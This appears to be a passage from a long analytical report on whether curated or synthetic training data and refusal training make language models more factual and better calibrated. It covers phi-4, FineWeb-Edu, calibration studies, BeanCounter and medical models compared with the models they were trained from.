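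Phi-4's developers began by running the model several times on each of a set of trivia questions to see how often it was right. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a polite refusal. It also wrote an unanswerable variant and a refusal for that variant. In a question about crossing the Atlantic, for example, it replaced Amelia Earhart with an invented Edgar Greenwood.

The fine-tuning examples then depended on how often phi-4 had answered a question correctly. If it was usually right, the example showed the correct answer. If it was usually wrong, the example showed a refusal. Examples with unanswerable questions also showed a refusal. A second stage used pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The model learned to prefer a correct answer to a refusal on questions it sometimes got right, and a refusal to a wrong answer on questions it sometimes got wrong.

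Abdin and colleagues measured the effect on SimpleQA. OSS Report's *phi 4*, a profile of the model, gives the shares of wrong and declined answers from their chart. The share of correct answers is the remainder, and the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempts that were wrong | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.8% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 93% | 6.9 |
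| After | 3.1% | 15.8% | 81.1% | 84% | 5.2 |

For every 1,000 questions, false answers fell from 900 to 158 and correct answers fell from 68 to 31. Abdin and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses gets some answers right by luck.

The usual score for SimpleQA nevertheless went down. F1 combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. The first fell from 6.8% to 3.1%, while the second rose from 7.0% to 16.4%. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number. With c as the share right and w as the share wrong, it simplifies to

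F1 = 2c / (1 + c + w)

Before the training this gives 0.136 / 1.968, or 6.9%, and afterwards 0.062 / 1.189, or 5.2%. The score falls despite the large drop in w because c halves, and w appears only in the denominator, next to a fixed 1. Abdin and colleagues list 3.0 for the released model in their main results and call it an F1 score, though it looks more like the share of correct answers. Either way, they accepted a lower score because they judged the new behaviour better for users.

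Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, the old version scores 6.8 − 90k per 100 questions and the new one scores 3.1 − 15.8k, so the new version scores higher once k exceeds 0.05. A user should therefore prefer the new version unless one right answer makes up for more than 20 wrong ones. With a penalty of one point, which is one of those Kalai and colleagues propose, the score improves from −83 to −13.

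A score of −13 is still worse than declining everything, which would earn zero. When the trained phi-4 answered a SimpleQA question, it was wrong 84% of the time. OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined fewer questions and was wrong in 54% of its answers. Training made phi-4 decline much more often, but it remained poor at identifying which obscure questions it could answer. Its developers also admit that it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name. The small change in correct answers deserves some caution, since OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's items are faulty.

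The textbook-style data cannot explain the drop in false statements, because phi-4 had already trained on all of it when it declined only 3.2% of questions. The model went through other fine-tuning between the two measurements, but Abdin and colleagues attribute the change to the refusal examples. Those examples added information about phi-4's own failures, which no textbook contains. The same procedure should work on a model trained on ordinary web data.

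### Synthetic textbooks since phi-4

Microsoft's later phi models focus on reasoning. In April 2025 the company released Phi-4-reasoning, made by fine-tuning phi-4 on problems of suitable difficulty with worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* says the model outperforms much larger open models on reasoning tasks. A successor that also handles images followed in 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to know when to think*. Worked solutions teach a model how to approach a problem but add few rare facts, so there is little reason to expect them to improve its factual recall.

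Other developers also use synthetic pretraining text, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) covers its use in training runs of trillions of tokens. The way this text is generated affects its accuracy. A prompt published in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and its Impact* (2024) gives the generator a topic, some keywords and a choice of intended readers, and calls for specifics such as "critical dates and figures in history". If the generator has to supply those dates from memory, it may get them wrong, and the small model then learns the error from a text that looks like a textbook.

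The risk grows when the generator is small. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used models such as Mistral-7B to write textbook chapters from keywords drawn at random from web pages. The researchers aimed for factual accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model has the same trouble with rare facts as phi-4, and telling it to be accurate does not supply the facts it lacks.

Starting from real documents should help. In medicine, *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that Kweon and colleagues generated 158,000 short questions and answers about synthetic clinical documents based on a collection of patient cases. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a system that draws on a searchable collection of text and organises synthetic textbooks as whole books instead of rewriting passages one at a time. This improved results in two model settings,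 but the researchers trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much of the improvement was due to chance differences between training runs.

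## Filtering the web for educational text: a controlled test of calibration

In 2024 a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, filtered web pages for educational value, much as the phi-1 team had filtered code. The resulting corpus, FineWeb-Edu, is less strictly curated than Galactica's journals, since anyone could have written the pages. But it is large enough for pretraining, so researchers can compare models trained on it with similar models trained on ordinary web data. In February 2026 a group from Google and EPFL, a Swiss university, published a comparison that covered confidence as well as accuracy.

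### How the filter chooses pages

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. They extracted the text and removed adult sites, non-English pages, near-duplicates, and pages that simple rules flagged as low quality. This left 15 trillion tokens, which they called FineWeb. The educational filter then kept 1.3 trillion, or about 9%.

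Even removing duplicates, the simplest of these steps, can make the data worse. When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, the oldest ones lost up to 90% of their text. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth that remained was worse training text than the pages the team had removed, with more advertising and keyword lists. The team switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

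For the educational filter, Meta's Llama-3-70B scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5. Under its prompt, a page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. The third point requires that the page suit educational use and introduce key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth is for pages perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the prompt for other languages, changing it only to name the language.

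Running such a large model on the whole web would cost too much, so a classifier with 110 million parameters learns to predict its scores and then rates every page. The filter drops pages that score below 3. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which follows the same procedure for German, used 500,000 scored pages to train its classifiers.

The prompt's criteria, like those for the phi-1 ratings, do not include accuracy, so a clear lesson with a wrong date can pass. An accurate court ruling may fail because it is not useful to a schoolchild.

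The classifier also responds to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Some areas, such as science, already scored much higher than others before the rewriting, so the filter changes a corpus's mix of subjects as well as how well its pages teach.

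The original ratings are part of the problem. Students who applied the same prompt to 100 pages scored them on average 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

Despite these faults, the filter raises test scores. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on MMLU and ARC's school science questions. Like the phi team, they did not measure whether the models' confidence also became more accurate.

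### Accuracy and confidence in 18 models

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of text. The web part of each mixture came from one of three corpora. RefinedWeb served as the ordinary web data, although its developers had cleaned it with simple rules and removed duplicates. The other two were FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which uses a different model-based quality filter. Each corpus made up 65% of one mixture, 45% of another and 25% of a third. The rest of each mixture was code and reference material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers.

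The models were then tested on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks in four categories: school-level science, common sense about everyday physical and social situations, language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another), and semantic tasks such as spotting paraphrases and working out what a pronoun refers to.

For each benchmark, Fan and colleagues recorded the model's accuracy and its confidence, meaning the average probability it gave to the answers it chose. They calculated the correlation between the two within each category. A correlation of 1 means that confidence rises linearly with accuracy across benchmarks, and −1 means that it falls linearly as accuracy rises. The table shows the changes when FineWeb-Edu replaced RefinedWeb, averaged over the three proportions.

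| | Accuracy, 240M (points) | Accuracy, 1B (points) | Correlation, 240M | Correlation, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | +5.0 | −4.4 | 0.68 → −0.12 | −0.26 → −0.10 |
| Science | +2.1 | +2.5 | 0.82 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| Common sense | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.08 → −0.07 | −0.09 → −0.12 |
| Semantic tasks | +1.0 | −1.3 | −0.21 → −0.08 | −0.07 → −0.13 |

The small model became more accurate at language inference, but its confidence stopped tracking its accuracy. The larger model became less accurate, while the correlation between its confidence and accuracy rose by 0.16 but stayed below zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume that a filter's effect on a small model will hold for a larger one. They suggest that the filter removes varied kinds of language that small models need to judge their own inferences, but they did not test this explanation.

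The science results were more consistent. Accuracy rose at both sizes, as expected from a filter that favours school material, and the correlation fell slightly.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same collection of instructions and answers. These are the results for the larger models:

| | Accuracy, RefinedWeb | Accuracy, FineWeb-Edu | Correlation, RefinedWeb | Correlation, FineWeb-Edu |
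|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 43.2% | 44.1% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Science | 54.3% | 55.1% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Common sense | 51.2% | 50.8% | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Semantic tasks | 52.8% | 52.4% | 0.11 | −0.44 |

FineWeb-Edu now had the lower correlation in every category. The gap was largest on semantic tasks, at 0.55. The advantage in science shrank to 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues write that FineWeb-Edu still lost accuracy on language inference, but less than before. Their figures, however, show it 0.9 points ahead.

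### Why the correlation is weak evidence about calibration

Fan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of good calibration, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose Model D gets 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions right on four tests, with average confidence of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Its correlation is 1, but it is overconfident by at least 25 points on every test. Model E gets 50%, 52%, 54% and 56% right, with average confidence of 56%, 54%, 52% and 50%. Its correlation is −1, although its average confidence is never more than 6 points off. Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy across individual answers. The researchers had the probabilities to calculate it but did not report it.

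Each correlation also rests on only four points, because language inference has four benchmarks. If accuracy and confidence were unrelated and roughly normally distributed, a correlation across four points would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Averaging over three mixtures helps only a little, because all three models are tested on the same four benchmarks.

One of the four benchmarks has 56 questions but counts as much as another with 9,815. Ten more wrong answers on the short one would lower a model's average for the category by about 4.5 points, as large as the drop in the billion-parameter models. These models also scored close to chance. Two of the benchmarks have three answer choices per question and the other two have two, so random guessing would average about 42%. After fine-tuning, the larger models scored 43% to 44%.

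Varying the share of code in the mixture gives a rough idea of the noise. As it rose from 25% to 35% and then 45%, the larger models' correlation on language inference before fine-tuning went from −0.32 to −0.64 and then to 0.26. There is no obvious reason why calibration should worsen at 35% code and then improve at 45%. Swings of this size make the small model's drop of 0.80 much less striking.

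The best argument for a real effect is that FineWeb-Edu had a lower correlation than RefinedWeb in 13 of 16 comparisons, across two sizes, two stages of training and four categories. But the RefinedWeb mixtures also used an older code collection than the others, so the web pages were not the only difference. The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu mixtures used the same code collection, and FineWeb-Edu had a lower correlation than DCLM in only 10 of 16 comparisons. The comparisons also reuse the same models and tests, so they are not independent.

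The experiment therefore supports a modest gain in science accuracy but leaves the effect on calibration open. It showed no sign that educational text improved calibration, which is a reason not to assume that better test scores bring better calibration. Even a real effect in models this small might not carry over to the far larger ones that people use.

It also might not survive later training. On language inference, mixtures with a higher correlation before fine-tuning tended to have a lower one afterwards, at both sizes. Fan and colleagues nevertheless advise developers who want good calibration to prioritize the choice of pretraining text over later corrections. Their results for science and common sense, where the ranking of mixtures partly persisted, fit this advice better.

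### The larger effect of instruction tuning

Most people use instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning has a clearer effect on calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. It calculates expected calibration error from the probabilities each model gave to all four answer options. These results are for a plain prompt without chat formatting.

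| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19. The Brier score got worse for every model, as it did from Model A to Model B in the earlier example. The increase in calibration error ranged from 2 points in the larger Llama to 32 in the smaller Gemma, so it seems to depend heavily on how a developer carries out the training.

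Chat formatting added another 2.7 points of error. To find out why, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model how likely an answer was to be correct, presenting the answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining. Asking models to state their confidence in words or percentages did not remove the gap between pretrained and tuned versions.

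A theory from Apple helps explain why pretrained models start out so well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) look at calibration over the meaning of an answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer when a model is asked for the capital of France. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%.

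If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could predict its training text better by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of that kind would improve its predictions. They argue, without a full proof, that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn. Learning them requires the model to be able to predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer.

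The theory predicts poor calibration after training that rewards preferred answers, because the model is no longer learning simply to match text. It predicts the same for step-by-step reasoning, because the model often can't predict its conclusion before working through the problem. More than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics largely supported these predictions. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones were no better. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. With step-by-step reasoning, pretrained models became underconfident in mathematics. Their most common answer was usually right, but too few of the 50 samples agreed on it.

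Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on example answers left it fairly well calibrated, but further training on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, made it badly miscalibrated. Phi-4's developers used such pairs to teach it to decline to answer, so a method that reduces false answers may also distort the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Fan and colleagues used only example answers, so their experiment leaves out the later training that seems to harm calibration most.

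Under this theory, if pretraining on ordinary web data already produces good calibration, cleaner text can improve it little on most questions, except where the web is wrong. A model can match how often its training text says that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and still be confidently wrong about arthritis. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA. Text without such myths should help there. But the theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, so it does not imply that a model trained on textbooks will be well calibrated when a user asks about something else.

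### Company filings and Wikipedia

Stronger claims for curation come from finance. *Specialized Data Could Improve AI*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, credits the BeanCounter corpus with "higher accuracy and lower toxicity". BeanCounter contains 159 billion tokens of documents that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy (2024) expect these filings to be more factual than web pages because executives must certify them and companies face legal penalties for false statements. Less than 0.1% of the text appears in C4, a widely used web corpus.

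Wang and Levy continued the pretraining of two small models, phi-1.5 and the general model Pythia-1.4B, on a billion tokens of filings and compared each with its original version. They had the models continue about 100,000 prompts, some of them toxic. The share of toxic continuations fell from 5.8% to 3.9% for Pythia and from 2.2% to 1.8% for phi-1.5, the 33% and 18% reductions that the article reports. Phi-1.5's average toxicity score, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell by less than 2%.

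The accuracy in the article's headline comes from two finance tasks: labelling the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, and judging whether a news sentence is good or bad for a company's share price. Scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Levy trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance could account for some of the gain. More importantly, a model can do both tasks well and still invent a company's revenue. The researchers did not test whether the models' own statements were true, so the case that BeanCounter makes models more factual rests on where its text came from.

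Phi-1.5 also lost some general ability. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, fell from 17.0% to 12.5%. Guessing gives about 10%, so most of its small advantage over chance disappeared. Pythia's general scores stayed about the same or improved slightly, but it had started close to chance on MMLU-Pro. Wang and Levy acknowledge that a company can obey disclosure rules in its filings and still mislead readers, and that a model trained on such filings might learn to do the same. They moved text from known frauds into a separate part of the corpus, but there is no list of statements that are merely slanted.

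An earlier experiment did test how reliable text affects a model's own statements. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), Lee, Ping and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia alone. They had it continue passages from their opening text, then measured the share of names, dates and similar details in its writing that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. That share was 52.4% before the extra training and 52.5% after.

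The model's original training text already included Wikipedia, which may partly explain why training on more of it changed so little. Lee and colleagues also point to the way developers cut long documents into pieces for training. A piece may include the fact that "he" served as a senator from Illinois without naming him, so the model can attach the fact to the wrong person. When the researchers put the article's title in front of every sentence, the error rate dropped to 34.4%. It fell to 31.6% when they also trained the model only on the second half of each sentence, where the facts tend to appear.

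Together with a less random way of choosing words, the same changes cut the error rate of a 530-billion-parameter model from 33.3% to 14.5%, but its writing became much less varied. The measure also favors text that stays close to one article, because it counts correct details from elsewhere as errors. On a stricter measure, the share of the smaller model's continuations that Wikipedia clearly supported rose only from 2.9% to 7.6%, and nearly all of that gain came from changing how the model trained on the articles.

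## Medical models trained further on medical literature

Continued pretraining on professional text, which Wang and Levy did with company filings, is common in medicine. When a stronger open model appears, a medical version usually follows, partly for practical reasons. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that the leading commercial models are expensive and opaque, and that they raise concerns about patient privacy. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patient records in-house.

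The starting models are usually also public, so researchers can compare a medical model with the model it came from, which was impossible with Galactica.

### From Llama 2 to Meditron

Meditron, released in 2023, is a typical example. Its developers started with the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a general model from Meta. They trained these further on research articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and on clinical practice guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

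Training then continued as in ordinary pretraining, with the model predicting the text of the guidelines and articles. After enough of this, the model should continue a sentence about treating pneumonia with text more like that in a guideline. But this stage doesn't teach it to answer questions, or to indicate when the guidelines don't cover a case.

A model trained further on medical literature is still a text predictor, so users have to show it what an answer looks like, either by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning it. Meditron's developers fine-tuned the larger version on training questions from collections of medical exams, then tested it on other questions from the same collections.

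*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, an April 2026 survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues, describes a different method used for many newer medical models. Developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions, often written by a stronger general model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions and training reinforces the answers that earn a reward. The developers of Meerkat drew their worked solutions from medical textbooks, but most such training data comes from exams or is synthetic. A model's success after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that medical literature helps.

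### Medical models against their starting models

Jeong and colleagues compared each of seven medical language models, including both versions of Meditron, with the model it was trained from. The two models in each pair differed only in the medical training. The researchers tested them on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions based on medical exams, research abstracts and the medical subjects of MMLU.

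Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose a prompt for each model. They combined 11 formats with 10 sets of three worked examples, tried all 110 combinations on practice questions and kept the best. If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the researchers used it and varied only the examples.

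They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the gap between the two models each time. They counted a win or loss for the medical model only if the range containing the middle 95% of these gaps excluded zero, and a tie otherwise.

A year later, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten medical models and added questions about clinical notes, which doctors write about their patients. The table shows the medical models' results in both studies, as a percentage of comparisons, when the prompt included three worked examples.

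| | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, free response | 12.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| Exam-style questions, limited to the answer letters | 11.2 | 74.1 | 14.7 |
| Questions about clinical notes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

The 38.2% loss rate in the first row is the best-known evidence against medical training, but nearly two thirds of the losses came from two of the smaller models, Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which lost 22 of their 26 comparisons. The scoring was also strict, and counted an answer as wrong if the model repeated the list of options or chose several. When the researchers limited the models to the answer letters, the loss rate fell to 14.7%, while the win rate hardly changed. Many of the medical models' losses therefore probably came from trouble giving a clear answer rather than from missing medical knowledge. That is still a fault, since users need a clear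 answer, but it doesn't show that training on PubMed reduced the models' medical knowledge.

Under both ways of scoring, medical training seldom helped. Only BioMistral-7B won more comparisons than it lost both with and without worked examples in the prompt, and its starting point was low. OpenBioLLM-70B won 30.8% of its comparisons and lost none with examples, but won 7.7% and lost 23.1% without them. Two medical models that also handle images showed no improvement over their starting models.

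The developers of these models had nevertheless reported gains. Jeong and colleagues reproduced such gains by making their own comparison procedure less strict. Without worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons under the strict procedure. The figure rose to 70.5% when the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. Part of this increase comes from counting chance differences as wins, because exact ties are rare and two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons under that rule.

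Earlier comparisons were also often uneven. Meditron's developers fine-tuned their model on one exam collection, then compared it with a rival that had not been fine-tuned on that collection. The 2025 study covered nine families of medical models. Developers had compared six of these families with their starting models, but none of the developers had tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

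Jeong and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining adds little because the starting models may already have been trained on much of the same literature. Most of the medical models were trained on PubMed articles, which are also often included in the open collections used to train general models. This may also be why Lee and colleagues' model gained little from more Wikipedia. Further training can also disrupt facts a model has already learned, so a corpus with little new information may even do harm.

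Clinical notes should be a better test of practical value, since they are full of abbreviations, jargon and grammatical errors that rarely appear in journals. The tasks included working out what an acronym meant and whether a patient had asthma or diabetes. The medical models won more often on these tasks than on exam questions, but still lost more than half of the comparisons. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same questions. The medical models then did slightly better on exam-style tests, by an average of 1.6% in accuracy, but no better on clinical notes.

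These studies covered models released by 2024 and measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers. They did not test whether a medical model makes fewer false statements in its explanations or declines to answer more often.

### Hallucination in unmatched models

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks designed to provoke hallucination. The median share of answers without hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. They conclude that reliability comes from the broad knowledge and reasoning ability a model gains in large-scale pretraining, rather than from narrow medical training.

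The tasks come from the Med-HALT benchmark. Three test reasoning by requiring the model to judge whether a suggested answer is right, recognise that none of the options is correct, or notice that a question is nonsense. The other four test memory, for example by giving the model a paper's PubMed number and asking for the title.

Kim and colleagues did not match the medical and general models for size or age. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they tested three medical models, PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all based on early Llama models. MedAlpaca and AlpaCare had 13 billion parameters. The general models were newer and included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0. Several had been trained to reason at length before answering. The revised paper adds MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, which is closer in age to the general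 models but still belongs to a family of small open models.

The conclusion about narrow training therefore doesn't follow, because the comparison did not include an early Llama model without medical training, which might have done just as badly as MedAlpaca. The memory tasks make the mismatch worse, because larger models have more room for arbitrary facts. A paper's PubMed number, which a doctor would look up anyway, follows no pattern that a model could learn, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

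The scoring in the March version also did little to measure honesty. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point, with no separate score for declining. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a penalty of 0.25 makes answering worthwhile whenever a model is more than 20% confident. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so guessing still gains points on average.

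Kim and colleagues also had doctors and other clinical experts look for hallucinations in answers about 20 published hospital cases. This is closer to real use, but all five models they checked were general models, so the test cannot show what medical training does.

The result is still useful to someone choosing between the models that existed at the time, because the leading general models hallucinated less than the medical ones. To find out whether medical training caused the difference, researchers have to compare each medical model with the model it was trained from.

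### Gains on exams and losses on hospital records

Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with their starting models. They first used eight existing question sets, mostly from exams. Twelve medical models beat their starting models on average. The exception was ClinicalGPT-R1, whose result Ren and colleagues attribute to irregularities in its parameters.

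They then built their own benchmark, MR-Bench, from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. In one task, the model is given a patient's history, diagnoses and procedures with part of the medication list hidden, and must choose the missing drug from eight options. Some of the wrong options interact dangerously with the right one. In the other, it must choose the procedures the patient received. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

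| Medical model | Starting model | Existing tests: before | Existing tests: after | MR-Bench: before | MR-Bench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 | 51.6 | 37.1 | 26.9 |
| m1 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 | 39.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6 | 58.4 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 57.8 | 28.5 | 37.3 |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 57.9 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
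| BioMed-R1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 61.3 | 28.5 | 39.7 |

On the existing tests, MedGemma gained 7.6 percentage points and BioMed-R1 gained 9.8. Ren and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of about 17% and 20%, though their table gives 19% for BioMed-R1. MedGemma's gain also shows why Kim and colleagues' comparison is misleading, since a medical model can be weaker than the leading general models and still outperform the model it came from.

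This is the strongest evidence in favour of medical training, but it is not evidence for continued pretraining on medical literature. The survey classifies all 13 models under fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and none under continued pretraining. Developers had also trained some of the models on the question collections used to test them. Jeong and colleagues left one of these, Med42, out of their exam comparison for this reason, but Ren and colleagues included it. Ren and colleagues also tested every model under the same protocol, so some models may have had an advantage because the prompt suited them better.

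The pattern of gains is consistent with the models having practiced exam questions. BioMed-R1's score on MedQA, which consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, rose from 51.8% to 76.9%. On PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research papers, it rose only from 77.6% to 78.3%. None of the seven medical models based on Llama 3.1 gained more than 1.3 points on PubMedQA.

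The extra training may also narrow what the models do well. Six of those seven models did worse than Llama 3.1 itself on a Chinese-language medical test. AlphaMed dropped the most, from 42.5% to 29.4%, even though its average across all eight tests rose. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because medical training data is mostly in English.

On hospital records, the benefit of medical training depended heavily on the starting model. The version of HuatuoGPT-o1 built on Llama 3.1 had a relative gain of 31%, while the version built on Qwen 2.5, a much stronger starting model, gained 1.5%. The two versions finished within four points of each other, so medical training seems to have helped the weaker model catch up more than it added anything new to the stronger one. MedGemma scored more than a quarter lower than its starting model on MR-Bench. Ren and colleagues infer that exam-based training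 data doesn't reflect the complexity of real records.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an untuned general model, had the highest average among these small models on both the existing tests (66.0%) and MR-Bench (43.6%). A general Qwen3 model with half as many parameters scored 62.5% on the existing tests, more than any of the medical models. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 64.1% on MR-Bench. A newer general model may therefore be a better choice for a hospital than an older one with medical training, though the same training might still improve Qwen3.

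All of these tests are multiple-choice, and scores for written advice can depend heavily on the grader. In HealthBench, a test of health conversations, a language model grades each reply against criteria written by doctors. When Ren and colleagues had two models grade the same replies, the score was 0.25 with GPT-4.1, the official grader, and 0.42 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. That gap of about 17 points is larger than any average gain in the table above.

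### Confidence in medical answers

Few researchers have compared a medical model's confidence with that of its starting model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for UltraMedical and Llama 3.1 Instruct, using two tasks that involve medical jargon. UltraMedical was less accurate on both tasks. Its calibration was also clearly worse, especially among its most confident answers. A doctor who double-checks only the answers the model is uncertain about would miss errors in the confident ones.

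UltraMedical gained 6.4 points over the same starting model on Ren and colleagues' existing tests, and 12.4 points on hospital records. A medical model can therefore do better on exams while its confidence is a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct on another medical task. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the medical content may not be the cause. UltraMedical's developers trained it on preferences between answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that this kind of training badly damaged calibration in a general model. Separating the two effects would require giving Llama the same kind of training with non-medical questions.

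*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had an average expected calibration error of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Molmo, a general model of the same size. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But LLaVA-Med was not made from Molmo, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

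More worryingly, LLaVA-Med's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A correction method lowered the calibration error to 0.26 but raised this figure only to 55.1%. The model's average confidence became more realistic but was still little help to users in deciding which answers to trust.

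Other evidence favours medical models. *Fact or Guesswork* (2025) asked models to judge simple medical facts and found that two medical models, Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B, were better calibrated than several general ones, although Meditron was still overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%. The general models came from different families, including Qwen and Phi, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training either. Part of Meditron's advantage may come from its lack of instruction tuning rather than from its training on medical guidelines. It was built on the purely pretrained version of Llama 2, and such models are usually well calibrated, whereas Phi-3.5-mini had already been instruction-tuned.

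The most direct test of honesty is to ask questions that a model should not answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) built such a test, MetaMedQA, and argued that language models lack the awareness of their own knowledge needed for medical reasoning. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, the test has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, some of them ambiguous, unanswerable or about fictional medicine. Besides the usual options, the model can choose "None of the above" or "I don't know / cannot answer".

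The version in *Medmarks* scores only whether the model picks the expected option. A model that honestly says it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question gets no credit. An overall score therefore mixes medical knowledge with the ability to recognise a bad question. To learn whether medical training improves that ability, researchers would need to report scores on the unanswerable questions separately from the rest, for both a medical model and the model it was trained from. Med-HALT's questions with no correct option could serve the same purpose, but Kim and colleagues used them on models that were too different to isolate the effect of medical training.

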